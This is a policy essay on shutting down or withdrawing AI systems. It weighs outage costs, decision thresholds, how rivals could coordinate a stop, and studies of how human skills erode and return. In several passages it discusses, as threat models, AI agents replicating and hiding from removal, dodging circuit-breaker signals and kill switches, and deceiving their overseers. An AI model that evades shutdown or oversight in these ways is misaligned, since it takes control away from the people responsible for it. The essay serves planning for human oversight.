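The harm a shutdown does depends on how much people rely on what is switched off. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the machines still needed repair by hand. Fewer than 1% of Windows computers had crashed, but many of them did work that others depended on. Hospitals postponed operations, and Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

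This was an accident with ordinary software, whereas a planned shutdown of AI could spare the most important services or give them warning. But everyone expected the computers to be working again within days. If a hospital had to do without its AI for months, it would soon be unable to keep postponing work.

Italy's temporary loss of ChatGPT in 2023 was a small test of withdrawing an AI system. On 31 March, Italy's data protection authority announced an order against ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked Italian users until 28 April. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools to bypass the block also rose, so some of the recovery may have come from programmers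 returning to ChatGPT. ChatGPT was only four months old, so this is weak evidence about how disruptive a similar order would be after years of reliance.

Reliance also affects how sure officials need to be before they act. Let p be the probability that a danger is real, H the harm that a shutdown would prevent if so, and C the cost of the shutdown. On average, the shutdown is worth ordering if

pH > C.

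Suppose withdrawing an AI system would cost $20 billion and could prevent $200 billion of harm. Officials should then withdraw it once they think the danger is more than 10 per cent likely to be real. If hospitals and utilities come to depend on AI so heavily that withdrawal would cost $100 billion, officials should wait until the danger is more than 50 per cent likely to be real. If spare staff and manual controls cut the cost to $10 billion, the threshold falls to 5 per cent, so officials can act sooner and on weaker evidence.

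*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* proposes a simpler rule, that officials use a class of measures once the damage from the incident exceeds roughly what the measures would cause. The trigger is clear but comes too late if the harm is growing fast, and officials would then do better to act on the damage they expect. Suppose the total damage doubles every day and a shutdown costs $20 billion. If officials wait for the damage to reach $20 billion and then take three days to carry out the shutdown, the damage will have reached $160 billion by the time they finish.

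### Who stops first

If only one company withdraws its model, it may lose its customers without making anyone much safer. If it has a third of the market and nine in ten of its customers switch to a rival with a similar model, total use of AI falls by only about 3 per cent. A country that closed its data centres would face a similar problem if its companies could rent computers abroad.

Two simple cases show what kind of agreement would help. In the first, two companies each gain 3 units from running a risky system, and each system does 2 units of expected harm to each company. A company is better off by 1 if it runs its system, whatever its rival does, so both run their systems. Each ends up with 3 − 4 = −1, whereas each would have ended up with 0 if neither had run its system. A promise to stop won't hold here unless someone can enforce it, because each company gains by breaking it.

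In the second case, a single running system does all the damage, a harm of 4 to each company. If the rival has stopped, a company does best to stop too, since running would leave it with 3 − 4 = −1 instead of 0. If the rival is running, a company does best to run as well, because it suffers the harm either way and running still gains it 3. The companies can therefore be stuck with both running or safe with both stopped, and in either situation neither gains by switching alone. To stop together, each needs only a reliable way to check that the other has stopped.

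The second case also has hysteresis. If both companies have stopped, neither will start again unless the gain from running exceeds 4. Once both are running, neither will stop alone as long as there is any gain. A temporary boom that raised the gain to 5 would start a race that continued after the gain fell back to 3. The companies could end the race at once with a joint, verified stop.

Real rivals probably face a mixture of the two cases. A single escaped system could harm everyone, as in the second case, but every additional system makes an escape more likely, as in the first. Companies also care about their reputations and about people's lives, which these calculations leave out. OpenAI acted alone when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so rivalry does not always prevent restraint. Withdrawing a company's only leading model while a competitor kept selling its own would be a harder test.

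States would find it even harder, because no court above them can enforce their promises. Players in RAND's exercises also had to consider asking for help from a country they suspected of attacking them. But a government can prepare for a shutdown without waiting for others. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience and risk management belong at the core of a competitive national AI strategy and are not a concession to rivals.

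### Hours to respond, minutes to spread

Whether a withdrawal comes in time depends on the speed of the harm as well as the speed of the response. Four days was soon enough to withdraw a chatbot that flattered people. In the same four days, a program that doubled its copies every six hours would double them 16 times, from one to more than 65,000.

In the invented outbreak, growth that is ten times as fast leaves people only about one twenty-fifth as long to respond. At a growth rate of 10 per cent a week, 100 copies that nobody was removing would take about 41 weeks to reach the border of 5,600. At 100 per cent a week, they would reach the border in about 11 days. The copies would multiply faster, and the border itself would fall to about 500, because a smaller population could replace 500 losses a week.

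Automatic circuit breakers can save the hours that people spend conferring. But they are only as reliable as the signal that triggers them, and a system that had information about that signal might avoid setting it off. They also raise false alarms, which are tolerable when a breaker pauses one program for ten minutes but could be disastrous if it cut off a country's electricity. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* therefore generally reserves the most severe measures for human decision. It also recommends that a breaker that fails should leave the system disconnected, which protects against sabotage but causes more accidental outages.

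Faster shutdown does not help if nobody notices the problem. Uuk and colleagues warn that people may be unable to detect the most severe incidents after deployment, trace them to their source or recover from them. In September 2026, companies were building kill switches for AI. But according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), researchers did not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

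### What a switch-off exercise could measure

Somani and colleagues recommend that AI developers hold regular exercises. These exercises can measure most of what is uncertain about withdrawal if people actually turn something off instead of only discussing it.

A hospital could first switch off its scan-reading AI in one department for an hour, with a team standing by to restore it if patients were at risk. It could then try a day and later a week. The longer trials matter because staff can cover a short gap by working overtime and postponing work. If the backlog grew by 40 scans a day, and the department could clear only 10 extra a day once the AI was back, a one-week trial would take four weeks to recover from. The hospital would also discover connections it had forgotten, such as a booking system that waits for the AI's report.

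Companies and governments could separately time how long people take to notice a planted fault, find someone with the authority to act, stop the system and confirm that it has stopped. They should report the slowest runs as well as the average, because an emergency may well fall on a holiday weekend. If most of the delay came from finding the right official, a faster off switch would make little difference.

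To measure how complete a removal is, organisers could plant harmless marked programs on a network and ask investigators to remove every AI agent they could find. Suppose the investigators found 150 of 200 planted programs, along with 30 real agents that nobody had listed. If real agents were as easy to find as planted ones, there would be about 40 unlisted agents, and about 10 would still be running. An agent that was trying to hide would be harder to find, so 10 is a minimum.

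Repeating the search with different numbers of planted programs would show whether a large outbreak could trap people as in the invented example. If investigators removed 75 of 100 programs in a week, and 750 of 1,000, they would be removing a fixed share and there would be no trap. If they removed only 75 each time, a larger outbreak could grow faster than they could remove it, so they would need to catch it early. Skilled people could play the part of a system that moves and hides during the search, but the results would still be optimistic for an AI system more capable than those people.

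## Do human skills return when AI is taken away?

Switching off a hospital's scan-reading AI for a week shows how well its doctors work without it, but finding out whether they would regain their old ability takes much longer. Suppose radiologists found 80 of every 100 tumours before the AI arrived, and find only 60 on the first day after it is removed. The first-day result doesn't show whether they will return to 80 after a year of ordinary practice, which would be a lag, or stay at 60, which would suggest hysteresis.

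A fair test of whether skills return needs at least three measurements of unaided work: before people use AI, just after they lose it, and again once they have practised for about as long as a beginner would need to learn the job. It also needs a comparison group that never used AI, because skills can rise or fall for other reasons. Most researchers have stopped after the second measurement.

### The first few minutes without AI

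*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments. In the first, 305 people worked through 12 fraction problems, some of them with GPT-5 in a sidebar that already held the answers. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. People who had used AI solved 57 per cent of these, compared with 74 per cent for the others. They also skipped 20 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for the others, although a wrong answer carried no penalty.

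Part of that gap probably arose because the researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people who were bad at fractions could solve that many with AI. In the second experiment, with 585 people, everyone first took a short test without AI. The gap shrank to 71 per cent against 77, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be chance. In the third experiment, which tested reading comprehension in 168 people, the figures were 76 per cent against 89.

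How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of those who had AI said they mainly asked it for answers. This group solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had AI. But people chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Each session lasted about 15 minutes, and there was no follow-up. Liu and colleagues worry that the effects of using AI for years could be hard to reverse, but acknowledge that they don't know whether the effects in their own experiments lasted even a few hours. The AI users had probably missed the practice that the others got and become used to quick answers, since adults are unlikely to forget fractions in 15 minutes. Either problem might disappear after a few more sums.

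In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school over a term. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a topic, the students practised, and then they sat an exam without help. Some classes practised with only their books and notes, while others also had a GPT-4 chatbot much like ChatGPT. A third group had a tutor version, which held the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and gave hints instead of answers.

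The plain chatbot raised practice marks by 48 per cent but lowered exam marks by 17 per cent, from about 32 out of 100 to 27, and the students who used it did not realise that they had learned less. The tutor version raised practice marks by 127 per cent and left exam marks almost unchanged. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the plain chatbot got the practice problems right only about half the time. Yet students did no worse in the exam on the kinds of problem where its reasoning had been wrong, which suggests that they had copied its answers without learning the method.

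The exam came at the end of the same session, and the researchers report no later test. The 17 per cent gap therefore measures learning that the students missed, and it is unclear whether a week of ordinary homework would have made up for it. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework did worse over a longer period. But even a lasting gap would show a failure to recover only if the students had since gone back to practising without AI.

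### Colonoscopies before, during and after AI

Doctors who inspect the bowel with a camera look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one is a standard measure of skill. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) used this measure to study 19 doctors at four Polish centres, who had been qualified for 28 years on average. Late in 2021 the centres installed an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and the doctors then worked with it on some days and without it on others. They found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before the system was installed, and in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they did without it in the three months after.

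This is a fall of about a fifth, and a missed growth can be fatal. A review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found no other direct evidence on whether clinicians keep their skills after using AI. But the doctors in this study were not a random sample, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

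Earlier trials had found that such systems raise detection by about eight percentage points, but these doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations with AI, a lower rate than before it was introduced. The difference could be chance. If it is real, either the doctors had begun to look less carefully whether or not the AI was on, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

The centres kept using the AI, so the study has no recovery period. The doctors were still doing about half of their examinations without it, so those with decades of experience are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less motivated and less focused. Habits of attention might well return sooner than lost knowledge would.

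In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, published in June 2026, a Norwegian team (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again, and aimed to do at least 100 examinations in each phase. The team counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres. Such a polyp is quicker to record than an adenoma because it needs no laboratory test.

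| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with under 1,000 past examinations | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. The less experienced doctors seem to have improved, but most of the improvement disappears once the team adjusts for which doctors did the examinations, because those who had found more polyps from the start did a larger share of them in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a lasting fall from 28 per cent to about 23. A fall as steep as the one in Poland would be just outside that margin, although the two studies counted different things.

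Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade after doctors stop using AI. Their results are consistent with that, but also with the Norwegian doctors never having lost any skill. The team did not test anyone unaided during the AI phase, so it cannot show that skills fell and then recovered. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without, so they may have paid little attention to it, and some doctors found its sound alerts disturbing. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The others in that group had by then gained many months of experience, which could have hidden a loss, and the study had no comparison group to show how much they would have improved without AI.

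A third study had a similar result. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years after AI arrived and found that their detection rate without AI did not fall. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues note that this study is also hard to interpret, because of ordinary learning over such a long period.

The Norwegian study comes closer than any other to testing whether skills return after AI is taken away. It is evidence against a lasting loss of skill in doctors who had each used AI for roughly 70 to 310 examinations, but much weaker evidence about doctors who have relied on AI for ten years.

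### What pilots keep and what they lose

Airline pilots have relied on automation for much longer than doctors have. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and switched off the automatic systems one at a time. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, mostly in highly automated aircraft.

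Most of the 16 pilots still held their course, height and speed reasonably well, though only two said they ever practised with all the automatic flying aids off. The pilots did much worse at keeping track of where they were and what came next. All had learned to navigate with radio beacons, but none still practised it, and only one completed the navigation exercise without a mistake. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading.

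The researchers also made instruments fail without the usual warnings. Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many did not work out what. When the altimeter gave a false reading, five pilots did not compare it with the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their assigned height. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 pilots followed the false readings until they triggered the warning that the aircraft was about to stall. Half of them triggered it at least four times.

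An experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) found the same division. They trained pilots to a good standard, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and work the controls, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures and recognising abnormal situations. American rules reflect this. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in clear weather, but after six months without flying must stop flying on instruments.

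This pattern is a problem for control over AI, because people who supervise a machine mostly need the skills that fade fastest. An engineer who takes over a power grid from a faulty AI system has to notice that a reading is wrong, compare it with others and decide what to do next. Pilots whose minds wandered more in flight made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues therefore suggest that people might keep these skills by actively following what the automation does, but warn that it is hard to concentrate on a system that seldom fails.

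Ordinary practice may not restore such skills either. Pilots who had rehearsed puzzling instrument readings at their airline did no better than those who had not, perhaps because they had rehearsed only a few familiar faults. If so, a hospital or power company that retrained its staff after withdrawing AI would have to include problems they did not expect.

Casner and colleagues tested each pilot on a single day. They had no earlier scores for the same pilots and did not retrain them, so they did not measure how much skill the pilots had lost or how quickly they could regain it.

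Research on memory gives some reason for optimism that skills return when AI is taken away. In 1885 the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus reported that a month after learning lists of nonsense syllables, he could recall little of them but could relearn them in about a fifth less time than they had first taken. Psychologists call this "savings" and have since found it in many kinds of learning. It suggests that a test on the first day without AI makes a lapsed expert look more like a beginner than they are.

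Savings also count against the idea that a person could be trapped. In Battu's equation, how fast people rebuild a skill depends only on how much of it they have now, so a surgeon who has lost nearly all their skill would learn no faster than a student at the same level. If surgeons keep some advantage that their current skill level doesn't show, they should recover from states that the equation treats as traps. An even simpler objection is that every surgeon once had no surgical skill and learned it because other surgeons taught them.

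### When nobody is left to teach

An occupation can lose its teachers. If hospitals stopped training radiologists, a student who wanted to learn the job 30 years later might have textbooks and old scans but nobody to explain their mistakes. Only existing experts can train new ones, and this self-reinforcing feedback can keep the number of experts at zero even after AI is gone.

How long a profession takes to recover depends on when training restarts. Suppose a profession has 1,000 experts, spread evenly across 30-year careers, and stops training newcomers when AI takes over. People later withdraw the AI. Students need the same teacher for five years, so every expert who will not retire within that time takes on two. Each new expert then does the same.

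| Years without training | Experts left | Time to get back to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 500 | 5 years |
| 20 | 333 | 10 years |
| 24 | 200 | 20 years |
| 25 or more | 167 or fewer | Never, without outside help |

After 24 years, only 33 of the 200 remaining experts can finish teaching a course before they retire. They train 67 newcomers, who start the next round of training. A year later the profession still has 167 experts, but none has time to train a successor. If AI is withdrawn before then, the profession recovers by itself after a lag, but after that point withdrawing AI is not enough to restore it.

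Real professions have more ways to recover than this one. Experts can postpone retirement or share students, and people can learn from abroad, from books or by trial and error. The US Naval Academy had dropped navigation by the stars from its courses by the mid-2000s because satellites did the job better. It brought the subject back in 2015, when the Navy was worried that an enemy might disrupt those satellites. Merchant officers had kept learning it, so the knowledge never died out. It would be harder to find another group that still had the skill if every country and every related profession handed the same work to AI at about the same time.

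The United States lost the ability to make Fogbank, a secret material used in the W76, a nuclear warhead carried by submarines. It had last produced Fogbank in the 1980s and had no other country to relearn the process from. When officials decided to refurbish the warheads, they recognised that they lacked the knowledge, experts and factory to make more. Government auditors, quoted by Fox News, explained that the responsible agency had kept few records and that "almost all staff with expertise on production had retired or left".

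According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), problems with Fogbank cost $69 million and delayed the first refurbished warhead by a year, to September 2008. Los Alamos National Laboratory later traced part of the trouble to a missing impurity. The material needed this impurity, which the original ingredients had contained but modern cleaning removed. The workers of the 1980s had not known that it mattered, so even perfect records of what they thought they were doing might not have been enough to reproduce the material.

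The $69 million is at best a rough guide to what the lost expertise cost. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which campaigns to reduce nuclear weapons, argues that the report showed terrible management rather than a lack of technical expertise. GAO puts much of the blame on management. The new factory opened about a year late because its schedule was unrealistic and people disagreed about safety rules, and officials didn't use a small pilot plant to solve problems early, though they had planned to. But GAO also reports that the knowledge was missing, so even better managers would have had to recover it, though probably at a lower cost.

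Fogbank shows that people can sometimes rebuild an expertise after nearly all the experts have gone, so in that case the loss was temporary. But conditions were favourable. The government had a great deal of money, plenty of skilled chemists and engineers in related fields, and old warheads that still contained the original material for comparison. It also had only one material to recover. A country that withdrew AI from its hospitals, courts and power stations all at once would have to rebuild many kinds of expertise at the same time, with people who might have relied on AI for most of their careers.

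AI could also help preserve the skills it displaces. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach et al., 2025) reports that doctors who learned colonoscopy with AI did better work afterwards than doctors who learned without it. This is weak evidence, because the study compared only six doctors, using past records. In the Turkish school, the tutor version avoided most of the harm but did not raise exam marks above those of students who used books. Still, if the last human experts had retired, an AI system that could do the job might be able to teach it. A government that planned a withdrawal several years ahead could use the system to train people. In an emergency there would be no time for this, and people who withdrew an AI system because it deceived them would be unwise to let it train the people replacing it.

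### Results that would decide it

The falls in performance measured so far are too small to test the dependence models properly. The doctors in Poland found about 21 per cent fewer adenomas, the students scored 17 per cent lower, and the largest gap in the fraction experiments was 23 per cent. In Battu's main example, people become trapped only after losing about 95 per cent of their capacity, and even the harshest version requires a loss of about three-quarters. In every version, people who have lost a fifth of a skill recover. Neither the Norwegian doctors' good results nor the Polish doctors' poor ones are therefore evidence about whether a trap exists.

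Battu's proposed experiment would be a better test if it followed whole teams that had lost most of a skill. It would be wrong to make a hospital's cancer doctors lose their skills for an experiment, but researchers could use simulators, or work in which mistakes do little harm. They would randomly assign teams to use AI for different lengths of time, then take it away and give every team the same amount of unaided practice. Half the teams would also get an experienced teacher. The researchers would keep testing the teams for longer than a beginner needs to learn the task.

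Battu's model would gain support if the heaviest users without a teacher stopped improving while their skill was still low, and if those with a teacher kept their regained skill after the teacher left. If all the teams ended up equally skilled, with or without teachers, that would count against a trap in that kind of work.

Such a study would have to be large. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that they needed 688 examinations in each phase to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 35 per cent. Five rounds of follow-up tests would need about 3,400 examinations for each group of doctors. With fewer, researchers could easily mistake a slow recovery for no recovery.

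The models of Frigerio, Lambiotte and their colleagues need a different test, because in them people can regain their skill by practising but may choose to use AI instead. Researchers could take an AI system away and later offer a weaker one to its former users and to people who had never used AI. If the former users kept accepting the weaker system while the others turned it down, their past use would be affecting their choice, as these models predict. If the former users refused it once they had relearned the work, a temporary ban would be enough to end their reliance on AI.

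The skipped problems in Liu and colleagues' first experiment matter because people who give up sooner have less time to relearn. In the simplified version of Lambiotte's model, with the same illustrative rates as before, doubling the rate at which people lose patience lowers the return threshold from 0.29 to 0.17. AI would have to become much less useful before people abandoned it voluntarily. But Liu and colleagues measured impatience a few minutes after the AI was removed, and found a clear difference in only two of three experiments. If the impatience fades within a day, it would hardly affect a withdrawal that lasts for months.

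The most useful evidence about an occupation may come from records that employers already hold. Hospitals, airlines and power companies could count how many staff can do a job without AI, how many of those could teach it, and when they will retire. In the invented profession, the number of experts falls steadily for 25 years, so that number alone doesn't show when it will be too late to train successors. The number of experts who still have time to train one reaches zero five years before the last expert leaves.
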